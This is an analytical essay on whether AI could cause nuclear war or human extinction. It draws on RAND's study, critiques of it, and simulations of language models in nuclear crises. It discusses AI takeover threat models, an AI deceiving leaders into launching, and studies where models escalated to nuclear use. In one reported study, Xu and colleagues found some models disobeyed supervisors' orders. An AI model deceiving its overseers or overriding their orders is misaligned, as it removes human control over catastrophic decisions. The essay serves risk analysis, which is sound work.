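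A commission of health experts convened by the medical journal The Lancet named nuclear war, and the famine that might follow, as a possible cause of human extinction within the next 75 years. UA.NEWS's *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the commission considered the probability low, so it disagrees with RAND less than its warning suggests. The commission listed the malicious use of AI, particularly to create biological weapons, as a separate extinction threat, so its finding on nuclear war does not concern a war started by an AI.

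### What an AI would need besides the weapons

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction by any of the methods they studied: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to survive without human maintainers.

Whether an AI aims to kill everyone matters because a nuclear war would leave survivors. For humanity to go extinct, somebody would have to keep killing people after the war, which is unlikely to happen by accident. An AI that only wanted power would have little reason to search for every remaining fishing village. It could still start the war, though, so the lack of this aim makes extinction less likely but does not reduce the risk of nuclear war.

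Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that AI catastrophe in general requires no hostility or explicit intention to harm people, and could also result from organisational failure or from competitors rushing to deploy AI. The industrial expansion that Greenblatt fears would fit their argument, because the AI would be trying to build factories rather than kill people. Even if they are right, extinction through nuclear war would probably need a deliberate effort to kill the survivors, whereas permanent changes to the planet could kill them as a side effect.

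For nuclear weapons, control of physical systems means the ability to get them launched. An AI without direct control might manage this by deceiving the people who give the orders, one of the three routes to nuclear use that RAND considered. But those people would presumably attack their own country's enemies. A president who wrongly believed that Russia had attacked would have no reason to bomb Madagascar or Uruguay. An AI trying to kill as many people as possible would need to redirect the arsenals of several countries toward the rest of the world, which is much harder than provoking one government into attacking another.

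An AI might also find it easier to use persuasion and concealment to start a war than to cause extinction. A deception about an incoming attack may only have to last until the first launch. Killing the survivors could take years, and they would have far more reason to be suspicious. If the AI still needed human helpers, it would have to recruit them in a world with damaged communications and persuade them to join a campaign that would end in their own deaths.

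An AI would find it especially hard to keep running without human maintainers after a nuclear war, for the reasons AI Impacts gave about power stations and chip factories. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, describes one speaker's argument that AI will become superintelligent before it can sustain itself. If civilisation then collapsed, the AI would stop working and some people would survive. The least certain part of the argument is the speaker's prediction that superintelligence will come before self-sufficiency.

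Vermeer thinks it is plausible that somebody will create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make AI systems more autonomous, and they have seen systems scheme and deceive. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that to do so, systems would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and gaining access to real-world systems. These abilities overlap with RAND's list.

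The four requirements are linked, because an AI skilled enough to run an economy without people would probably also be good at deceiving them and at operating machinery. The main uncertainty about such an AI would be whether its goals included killing everyone. Giving each requirement an independent 50 per cent chance of being met would put the chance of all four at only about 6 per cent, but this ignores the link between them.

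Even an AI with all four could not make the warheads more destructive. It would need another way to kill the survivors.

### Disease, heat and combined attacks

The researchers could not rule out an AI-driven pandemic as an extinction risk, but they could not determine whether it was a likely one. They judged the deliberate release of extremely powerful greenhouse gases to be a true extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis, though they were unclear what part AI would play.

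They also acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several methods. For example, a disease would not have to be as deadly if the attacker also used nuclear weapons against surviving communities. This makes the nuclear finding less reassuring, because even if nuclear weapons could not cause extinction alone, they might allow a wider attack to do so.

If a war left only a small population, the survivors would also be less able to withstand the next natural catastrophe, as RAND warned. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, notes that past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. A few million hungry people without working governments would be less likely to survive one than eight billion people with global trade and modern medicine. Extinction might come centuries after the war, and it would then be hard to say whether the AI had caused it.

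### The criticism that control comes first

In June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit based in Amsterdam, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that RAND's researchers had studied the wrong sequence of events. Conquerors, it said, seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and can then do as they like with the population.

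The reply's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which a country of 9 million surrendered, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. If an AI could take control of the world in a similar way, it could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the same order of events, in which AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals and extinction is the likely result.

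The Rotterdam example supports the claim that conquest can require few deaths, but the conquest also depended on the German army already in the Netherlands and on officials who could run an occupation. An AI that destroyed several cities would need robots or human collaborators to fill those roles. The Dutch also regained their independence in 1945, because other countries were still fighting Germany. An AI would have to defeat or control every major power before it could count on keeping the survivors subdued.

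An AI that took control would also not necessarily cause extinction. The Observatory says that an AI in charge could kill everyone "if desired", so the outcome would depend on the AI's motives, which RAND had set aside. Greenblatt estimates a 75 per cent chance that humanity would avoid extinction even if an AI takeover succeeded.

The Observatory also objected more broadly to RAND's method, saying that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, and that they were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves. A commenter on LessWrong answered that any AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should start by describing a strategy RAND had missed. That is a reasonable demand for testing RAND's hypothesis, but it is less reasonable as a standard of safety, because people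 can be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has thought of.

The same commenter defended the study's limits, writing that RAND had deliberately examined techniques that could cause extinction and was not trying to offer comfort about the horrors of nuclear war. The commenter added that losing control of the world would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The reply was that whoever controls a population can order part of it to kill the rest, as happened in past genocides, even with simple technology. The commenter was right that control would not make the weapons deadlier, but an AI with that control would not need them.

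RAND has also studied outcomes other than extinction. A RAND (2024) assessment for FEMA, the American emergency management agency, covered AI and nuclear war among other global catastrophic risks. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined how governments and developers should prepare for AI systems that escape human control.

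The criticism applies more strongly to the advice Vermeer draws from the study. He argues that society should not halt AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. These measures could help whether or not an AI turns against people. But a decision about halting development should also consider an AI takeover and wars that leave survivors, both of which the study's test for extinction excludes.

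### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The Observatory points out that RAND saw serious risks in two routes to nuclear use, deception and unauthorised control. The researchers did not count these as extinction risks because they concluded that "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk". The Observatory called this "hardly comforting". A war that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would not meet RAND's test for extinction, because 800,000 people would still be alive. Vermeer does not predict a death toll anywhere near that high, but his argument would hold even if one occurred.

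Humanity could survive without civilisation recovering. A few thousand people might be enough to rebuild a population over many generations, but not to run a hospital system or a modern power grid. Even hundreds of millions of survivors might struggle if the war had destroyed the industries that make fertiliser, medicines and spare parts. How quickly they recovered would depend on which regions escaped the fighting and how long the cold lasted.

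Sienicki and Sienicki treat irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment as catastrophes separate from extinction. A nuclear war could lead to either. An AI that no longer needed people might prevent them from ever regaining control, even if billions were still alive. If the AI still needed people, it might not survive the war, and they could then try to rebuild a ruined world. RAND's nuclear finding would be correct in both cases.

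## The case that human decisions remain the main danger

Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, argued in June 2026 that AI will not start a nuclear war "anytime soon" but is making people more likely to start one. In his AI Frontiers commentary, he complains that films, headlines and research grants have focused attention on machines that launch missiles. He thinks governments should worry instead about leaders whom AI has made more frightened, more rushed and worse informed.

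### Why leaders would keep the decision for themselves

Singer's main reason is political. Using a nuclear weapon would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and people who reach the top of a government rarely doubt their own judgement. Nobody expects a president to let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, so Singer finds it odd to expect a president to let an AI choose a nuclear strike. An elected leader who proposed this would face public outrage, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to order a launch. American law and a 2024 understanding between presidents Biden and Xi also support human control, though Singer thinks the two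 men agreed easily because neither would have considered anything else.

Singer also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for fast-moving conventional fighting, such as the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. He compares finding targets in that kind of fighting to finding a needle in a moving haystack. Nuclear targets are mostly large and fixed, and planners choose them in advance, so they don't need AI to find them. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He also sees technical problems, since an enemy could manipulate an AI system by feeding it false data, and developers have no past nuclear wars to train one on.

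This argument is persuasive about the formal authority to launch, but less so about the information that reaches the person who holds it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan for joint command and control that relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information. One of the plan's five priorities is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same effort.

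Singer's argument also does little to address the fear of a misaligned AI, because a system that deceived a president into ordering a launch would not need permission to launch weapons itself.

### An arms race that nobody can measure

Singer thinks competition in AI frightens governments more than earlier arms races did, because many leaders believe a small lead could be decisive and perhaps permanent. A country with fewer battleships could still fight effectively. Germany launched 17 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 against Britain's 29, and still fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States today with about a sixth as many warheads. Singer doubts that any government would feel safe with a sixth of its rival's AI capability, while a government that believed it was far ahead might feel invincible.

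Analysts can count ships and warheads, but they have no agreed way to measure how good a rival's military AI is or how well it would work in battle. In the 1950s, similar uncertainty led Americans to believe, wrongly, that the Soviet Union had a large lead in bombers and then in missiles. Singer thinks both errors contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

Leaders may also misjudge which side a new technology favours. Before 1914 many Europeans thought that railways and fast-firing artillery helped the attacker, which encouraged them to go to war quickly. Four years of trench warfare showed that they helped the defender more. In current discussion of AI, Singer sees the same belief that striking first brings an advantage.

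### Threats to the forces kept for retaliation

An arms race does not by itself give anyone a good reason to fire nuclear weapons, because the other side would fire back. AI could weaken this deterrent if it threatened the weapons a country keeps for retaliation. Oliver Guest describes how this might happen in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood*, a set of notes he wrote in 2022 and edited in 2023.

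Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive because an enemy cannot find them. Drones might gather much more data about where the submarines and launchers could be, and AI might search that data faster than human analysts can. AI might also help hackers disable weapons. Guest stresses that neither method has to work to be dangerous. Leaders who wrongly believe their weapons are vulnerable have the same reason to fire early as leaders whose weapons are.

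Guest gives several reasons for doubt. Finding a submarine is easier than destroying it, and an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a country's weapons at once. The United States could supposedly follow Soviet submarines for much of the Cold War, and no nuclear war resulted. Missiles in underground silos do not depend on being hidden. But a country that relied more on silos would be under pressure to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, and a false alarm could then start a war. Defenders could also use hacking tools to find and repair their own weaknesses.

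Guest's rough guess was that, if nobody builds transformative AI, AI would make nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30 per cent more likely. If the chance without AI's effects were 10 per cent, for example, it would rise to 13 per cent. He attributed about 45 per cent of the increase to threats against retaliatory forces, 30 per cent to delegating launch decisions, 20 per cent to bad information and 5 per cent to autonomous conventional weapons. He did not use a formal model and warned that more careful research might change these figures a lot.

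The low figure for autonomous weapons is consistent with *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023), which considers such weapons unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. The paper considers the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous.

### Striking before it is too late

Rapid progress in AI could make a state fear that it will lose its ability to retaliate, even if its weapons are safe today. The political scientist James Fearon showed in the 1990s how such fear can lead rational states into a war that leaves both worse off. The states face a commitment problem: they may be able to agree on terms that suit them now, but the weaker one cannot trust the stronger one to keep them after it grows even stronger.

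Suppose country B has a secure nuclear arsenal and learns that country A may be a year away from an AI system that could find and destroy that arsenal. B's leaders assign 100 to continued peace and 0 to being disarmed and at A's mercy. They assign 10 to attacking A now and suffering its nuclear retaliation, because they think a ruined country is slightly better than a conquered one.

Waiting gives B 100 if A fails and 0 if A succeeds. If A has a 50 per cent chance of success, waiting is worth 50, far more than war. Striking now is better only if B thinks A's chance of success is above 90 per cent. Leaders who considered nuclear war worse than subjugation would never strike.

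A smaller attack that might set back A's programme, such as sabotaging or bombing its data centres, would tempt B's leaders much sooner. If they rated this option at 60, after allowing for the risk of escalation, they would prefer it to waiting once A's chance of success passed 40 per cent. The first attack would therefore probably be non-nuclear, and the nuclear danger would come from A's response.

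A would suffer from either attack, so it has a strong reason to promise never to use its new advantage. B cannot rely on that promise, because once B's weapons are vulnerable, it cannot punish A for breaking it. A can also work out that B is tempted to attack, which gives A a reason to attack first.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and expected to lose it, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union. Before attacking A, B's leaders would need to be confident that the breakthrough was close, that it would work against nearly all their weapons and that A would take advantage of it. Intelligence agencies could seldom give them that confidence, although frightened leaders might not demand it.

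A believable agreement to share power would also help. If B expected an outcome worth 50 instead of 0 after A succeeded, waiting would always be worth at least 50. Nuclear war, worth 10, would never be better than waiting, and bombing the data centres would be better only if A's chance of success were above 80 per cent. Guarantees that would still bind A after the balance of power had shifted are hard to find, and fast progress would leave little time to negotiate them.

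Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would officially threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. The threat is meant to deter such attempts, but if it failed, nuclear-armed states would start attacking each other's most valuable infrastructure.

### Less time and worse information

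Singer thinks AI also shortens the time leaders have to decide, mainly through hypersonic glide weapons. AI-enabled control helps these weapons manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so they get closer before anyone detects them, even though they are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. He estimates that this would leave leaders fewer than ten minutes, down from the traditional 15 to 30. People decide badly under such pressure and tend to settle on the first ideas suggested. Many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its first days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

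AI is only part of this problem. During the Cold War, submarines firing from near an enemy's coast could already cut warning times to about the same length. Singer recommends that arms control focus on weapons that shorten the time for deliberation, which would make sense whether or not those weapons used AI.

False information could worsen a decision made with little time. Singer reports that leaders in the United States and Pakistan have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them. Few leaders would order a nuclear strike because of a viral video, but fakes could inflame a crisis by making people believe that the other side had committed an atrocity or begun to mobilise.

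An early warning system is a more serious target. Guest considers the possibility of a state or terrorist group hacking one to show a false attack and provoke a war between two other countries. He adds that the mere possibility of hacking could be harmful. Leaders who fear an attack are reassured when their sensors detect nothing, but they would lose that reassurance if they suspected tampering.

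### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Leaders might also get bad advice from AI. In 2024, Rivera et al. and Lamparth et al. published early tests of how language models behave in simulated military crises. The best-known later experiment is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the King's College London study that Singer mentions. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

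In 1965, the strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. Payne adapted this into 30 options, scored from minus 95 for complete surrender, through 0 for returning to the starting position, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models descriptions of the options but not the scores.

On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side learned the other's choice until both had committed. Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one up to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the change was unintended.

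At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for limited strikes, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, a much larger attack on the opponent's homeland. These percentages count games, so one use in a long game was enough. Singer's description of models that reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time" could easily suggest that they did so on nearly every turn.

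All-out strategic war was much rarer, occurring three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it deliberately once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, once after choosing a final nuclear warning and once after choosing a wider campaign of tactical strikes. Some of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, but the main text explicitly states that it did not. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

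| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14%, by accident |

Human leaders have avoided any use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Payne found that the models treated all-out war, rather than any nuclear use, as the line to avoid, and usually discussed tactical strikes as another way to put pressure on an opponent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

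GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between settings. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. He suspected that training had made GPT-5.2 tend to avoid escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override this tendency.

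The game's rules also help explain the results. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not count toward victory. A cautious player was therefore likely to lose. Payne also acknowledged that 21 games were too few to establish all of his findings with statistical confidence.

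### How the results change with the question

A much larger experiment produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Seventy-six scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis, and the rest concerned arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They put each prompt to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

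In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

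The contrast with Payne's 95 per cent is partly because the two studies counted different things. His games averaged nearly 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions each. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. The large remaining gap is probably because Payne's models faced an opponent that also escalated, under rules that rewarded escalation, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation.

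The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and chose no escalation more often than any other, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

The share of answers that chose nuclear options varied widely with the country being advised. Averaged across the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this may be reasonable, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the nuclear share by 8 percentage points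 for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The study had no answers from human experts for comparison, so it could not show whether people would have been more careful.

The language of the question can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, August 2026) tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with a rival, Beta, over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, Beta could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing badly, level or already certain to win, and ran each combination of model, situation and language 30 times. The prompts never mentioned civilians or ethics.

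When Alpha was certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing badly, the language hardly mattered, with launch rates of 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of English runs and 13 per cent of Japanese ones when Alpha was winning, but in every French and Portuguese run. Five models, including GPT-5.2, showed no such effect of language, and four of those five launched almost every time.

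Touchent then tested whether the language of the question or the language of the reasoning was responsible, using Claude Sonnet and the situation in which Alpha was winning:

| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in | Launch rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

The language the model reasoned in had the larger effect. In Japanese it wrote more often about moral duty and civilian deaths, and Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons conveys more of the human suffering they cause. But telling the model to reason in English raised its launch rate on English prompts from 40 to 93 per cent, so small changes to the instructions could matter as much as the language. A model from the same Claude family translated the prompts, which might have changed their meaning, but that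 would not explain the effect of asking for Japanese reasoning in an English prompt.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games, and launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's contest. None of these figures alone describes how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

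### What the simulations imply about real advice

None of these results shows that a model has the goal of harming humanity. Payne gave his models the role of a national leader in a struggle for territory. Touchent told the models that their leadership expected them to win, and presented the exercise as an academic game because several refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. A model that launches nuclear weapons under these conditions is pursuing the goal it was given. Payne's models deceived their opponents, which shows an ability that a misaligned system would need, but is no evidence that they would deceive their own users.

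Disobedience would be more relevant. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues tested twelve models in 2025 and found that some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes in a simulation. This is a worrying sign about control but weak evidence of a hidden goal, because a model might break an order to succeed at its simulated task. Stronger evidence would be a model that repeatedly sacrificed its assigned task to cause harm, across many different settings.

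Restraint in a test is not proof of good intentions either, since a misaligned system might recognise the test.

The experiments are more useful as evidence about the advice models give. A commander who asked a model once might get a recommendation that the same model would reverse if asked again. A government that tested a model only in calm scenarios might conclude that it was cautious. GPT-5.2 seemed cautious until Payne introduced deadlines, which a real nuclear crisis would almost certainly have. Testing a model only in Japanese might also lead to a different conclusion than testing it only in English.

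Singer would reply that leaders will not blindly follow a machine's advice on whether to launch nuclear weapons. He is probably right about the final decision, but a model can influence it much earlier. A president who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch may still read a crisis summary or choose from a list of options that an official prepared with a chatbot's help. If the list contains several kinds of nuclear threat and no concessions, the president might not notice what is missing. Officials could reduce this risk by checking whether the model's answers change across repeated runs, languages and deadlines, and by writing down their own options before consulting it.

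### Could better AI prevent a nuclear war?

AI might also make human decisions safer. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning systems could reduce the risk of war by recognising patterns faster and analysing data more thoroughly than people can. Leaders would then have more time to decide and to calm the crisis. This would counter the time pressure that worries Singer, provided that leaders used the extra time to check the evidence.

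Both sides of this debate can cite the false alarm of September 1983. A new Soviet warning system misread sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was largely untested, so he did not report an attack. A better system might have recognised the sunlight and never raised the alarm. But Petrov was right because he considered what an American attack would look like, which a system trained only to recognise missiles might not have done.

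Better warning systems could make false alarms rarer, but this would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch only if leaders did not become proportionally more likely to act on each one. Suppose that a system produces a false alarm once every ten years, and leaders have a 1 per cent chance of launching in response. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch is then about one in a thousand. If AI made false alarms five times rarer, that chance would fall to one in five thousand. But leaders might trust the improved system more, and if their chance of launching on a false alarm rose to 5 per cent, the yearly risk would return to one in a thousand.

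An AI system's accuracy would be hard to establish. Messmer points out that AI systems need a lot of training data and that very little exists from nuclear crises. A system that performed well in peacetime might misread an unusual crisis. Many of the most capable systems are neural networks, whose reasoning is hard to follow, so an officer with only a few minutes to decide might have no good way to challenge a warning. Messmer also mentions the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were supervising it.

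These problems are less serious when there is more time. Messmer suggests that AI could help verify arms control treaties, where inspectors could spend weeks checking a suspicious finding before anyone acted on it. Better verification might also ease the commitment problem, since a state that could check what its rival was building would have less reason to attack out of fear.

AI could help leaders in a crisis by questioning their first ideas. An AI adviser that quickly suggested alternatives and explained how the enemy might see each one could do some of the work that Kennedy's advisers did over several days. The models in Payne's games would have been poor at this, because they never offered a concession. But developers could test a model specifically for this ability, and a government could use it to suggest more options while leaving people to decide which to reject.

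Guest read a journal article making the stabilising case and was not convinced, but he took it seriously as a sign of official thinking because NATO's director for nuclear policy co-wrote it. His notes predate most of the current models. Nobody has yet shown in a realistic trial that AI would reduce mistaken decisions in a nuclear crisis. The simulations do not settle the question, because they tested models as leaders or advisers and did not measure whether people made better decisions with their help.

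## Could an AI cause nuclear weapons to be launched?

RAND's researchers considered three ways an AI might bring about nuclear use. A government could give an AI system a role in the decision, an AI could deceive the people who decide, or an AI could gain control of the weapons without permission. They concluded that existing safeguards rule this out. Most of these safeguards are steps that people must take between a warning and a launch.

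### How the United States authorises a launch

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of Congress or military commanders, and neither can overrule the order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) uses political scientist Peter Feaver's distinction between cases where the military wakes the president because it has detected an attack and cases where the president wakes the military, having decided to use nuclear weapons without such a warning.

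When the military wakes the president, events run roughly as follows:

1. Satellites detect the heat of missile engines almost immediately. Radars then look for the missiles in flight, and can pick up an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. Officers at several command centres judge how confident they are that the attack is real.
2. Officials hold an emergency conference and bring in more senior people until it reaches the president. In a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president at once. Advisers explain the options, and the president can choose a prepared plan, ask for a new one or wait.
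3. The president proves his or her identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card that presidents carry at all times.
4. Military commanders send the order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who carry it out.

Missiles could arrive in 15 to 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to fire back before they landed would have less than ten minutes to decide. Radar might not have confirmed the attack by then.

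Authentication proves only that the order came from the president, who may have acted on inaccurate information. People further down the chain of command are also poorly placed to correct a mistake. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal.

Much less is public about Russia and China. Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff reportedly each have a communications briefcase for authorising a launch, but it is unclear whether the president could act alone. In China, one leader holds the authority, as in the United States, but few warheads are deployed. Crews would first have to bring most of the arsenal to its launchers, which would give people more time to notice that something was wrong.

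The American safeguards are only a partial guide to the overall risk, because a war could start in whichever of the nine nuclear states has the weakest safeguards.

### A government gives AI a role in the decision

The closest known precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system also called Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had activated Perimeter, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If it had no link, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. Some form of the system may still be active.

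Perimeter followed fixed rules, so it could malfunction but could not develop goals of its own, and it left the final decision to a person. It still counts against Singer's argument that leaders will never share this decision with a machine. Perimeter was meant to take effect only after the leaders were dead, so they gave up no power while they were alive. It was designed to guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack, and some American writers have argued that the United States needs a similar system for the same reason.

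A modern version could use machine learning instead of fixed rules and leave out the official in the bunker. If that system were misaligned, it could launch nuclear weapons without deceiving anyone or breaking into anything. But a government would first have to build it, switch it on and decide not to include an override.

Schwartz and Horowitz studied one reason a government might let a computer launch nuclear weapons automatically. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Automating the launch might make the threat more believable, because the computer would launch regardless of the expected retaliation.

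Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version people control the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early warning system detects a NATO attack. They surveyed two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the one under human control.

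| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

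In the first public survey, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary threat. Still, 42 to 47 per cent favoured defying Putin. The second survey left out the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. With this softer wording, the effect on people's willingness to back down was too uncertain to count as a finding.

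The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an August article about the study, states that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down". The first public survey supports both claims, but the MPs' answers support only the claim about backing down. A nine-point difference among 117 MPs is also only about ten people.

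The scenario made the threat more believable than it would be in real life by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its rivals of this, and they might suspect a bluff. The study is reasonable evidence that some leaders could be tempted to automate a launch, and weaker evidence that they would gain much by it. It also suggests that leaders could have a motive to do this without an AI persuading them, because a machine that can't be talked out of launching might help them win a confrontation. But nobody would then be left to notice if the machine had made an error or acquired goals of its own.

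### How far AI has entered nuclear systems

No government has announced that it lets AI order a launch, but by late 2026 AI was being introduced into the work that comes before a launch decision. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American early warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, while human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by judging from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it was a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss.

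The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, also lists cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the uses of AI across nuclear forces and their supporting systems. It warns that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

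Most of this is still support work, and some of it should make false alarms rarer. But it puts AI between the sensors and the people who interpret their data, where an AI trying to deceive those people would have the greatest advantage.

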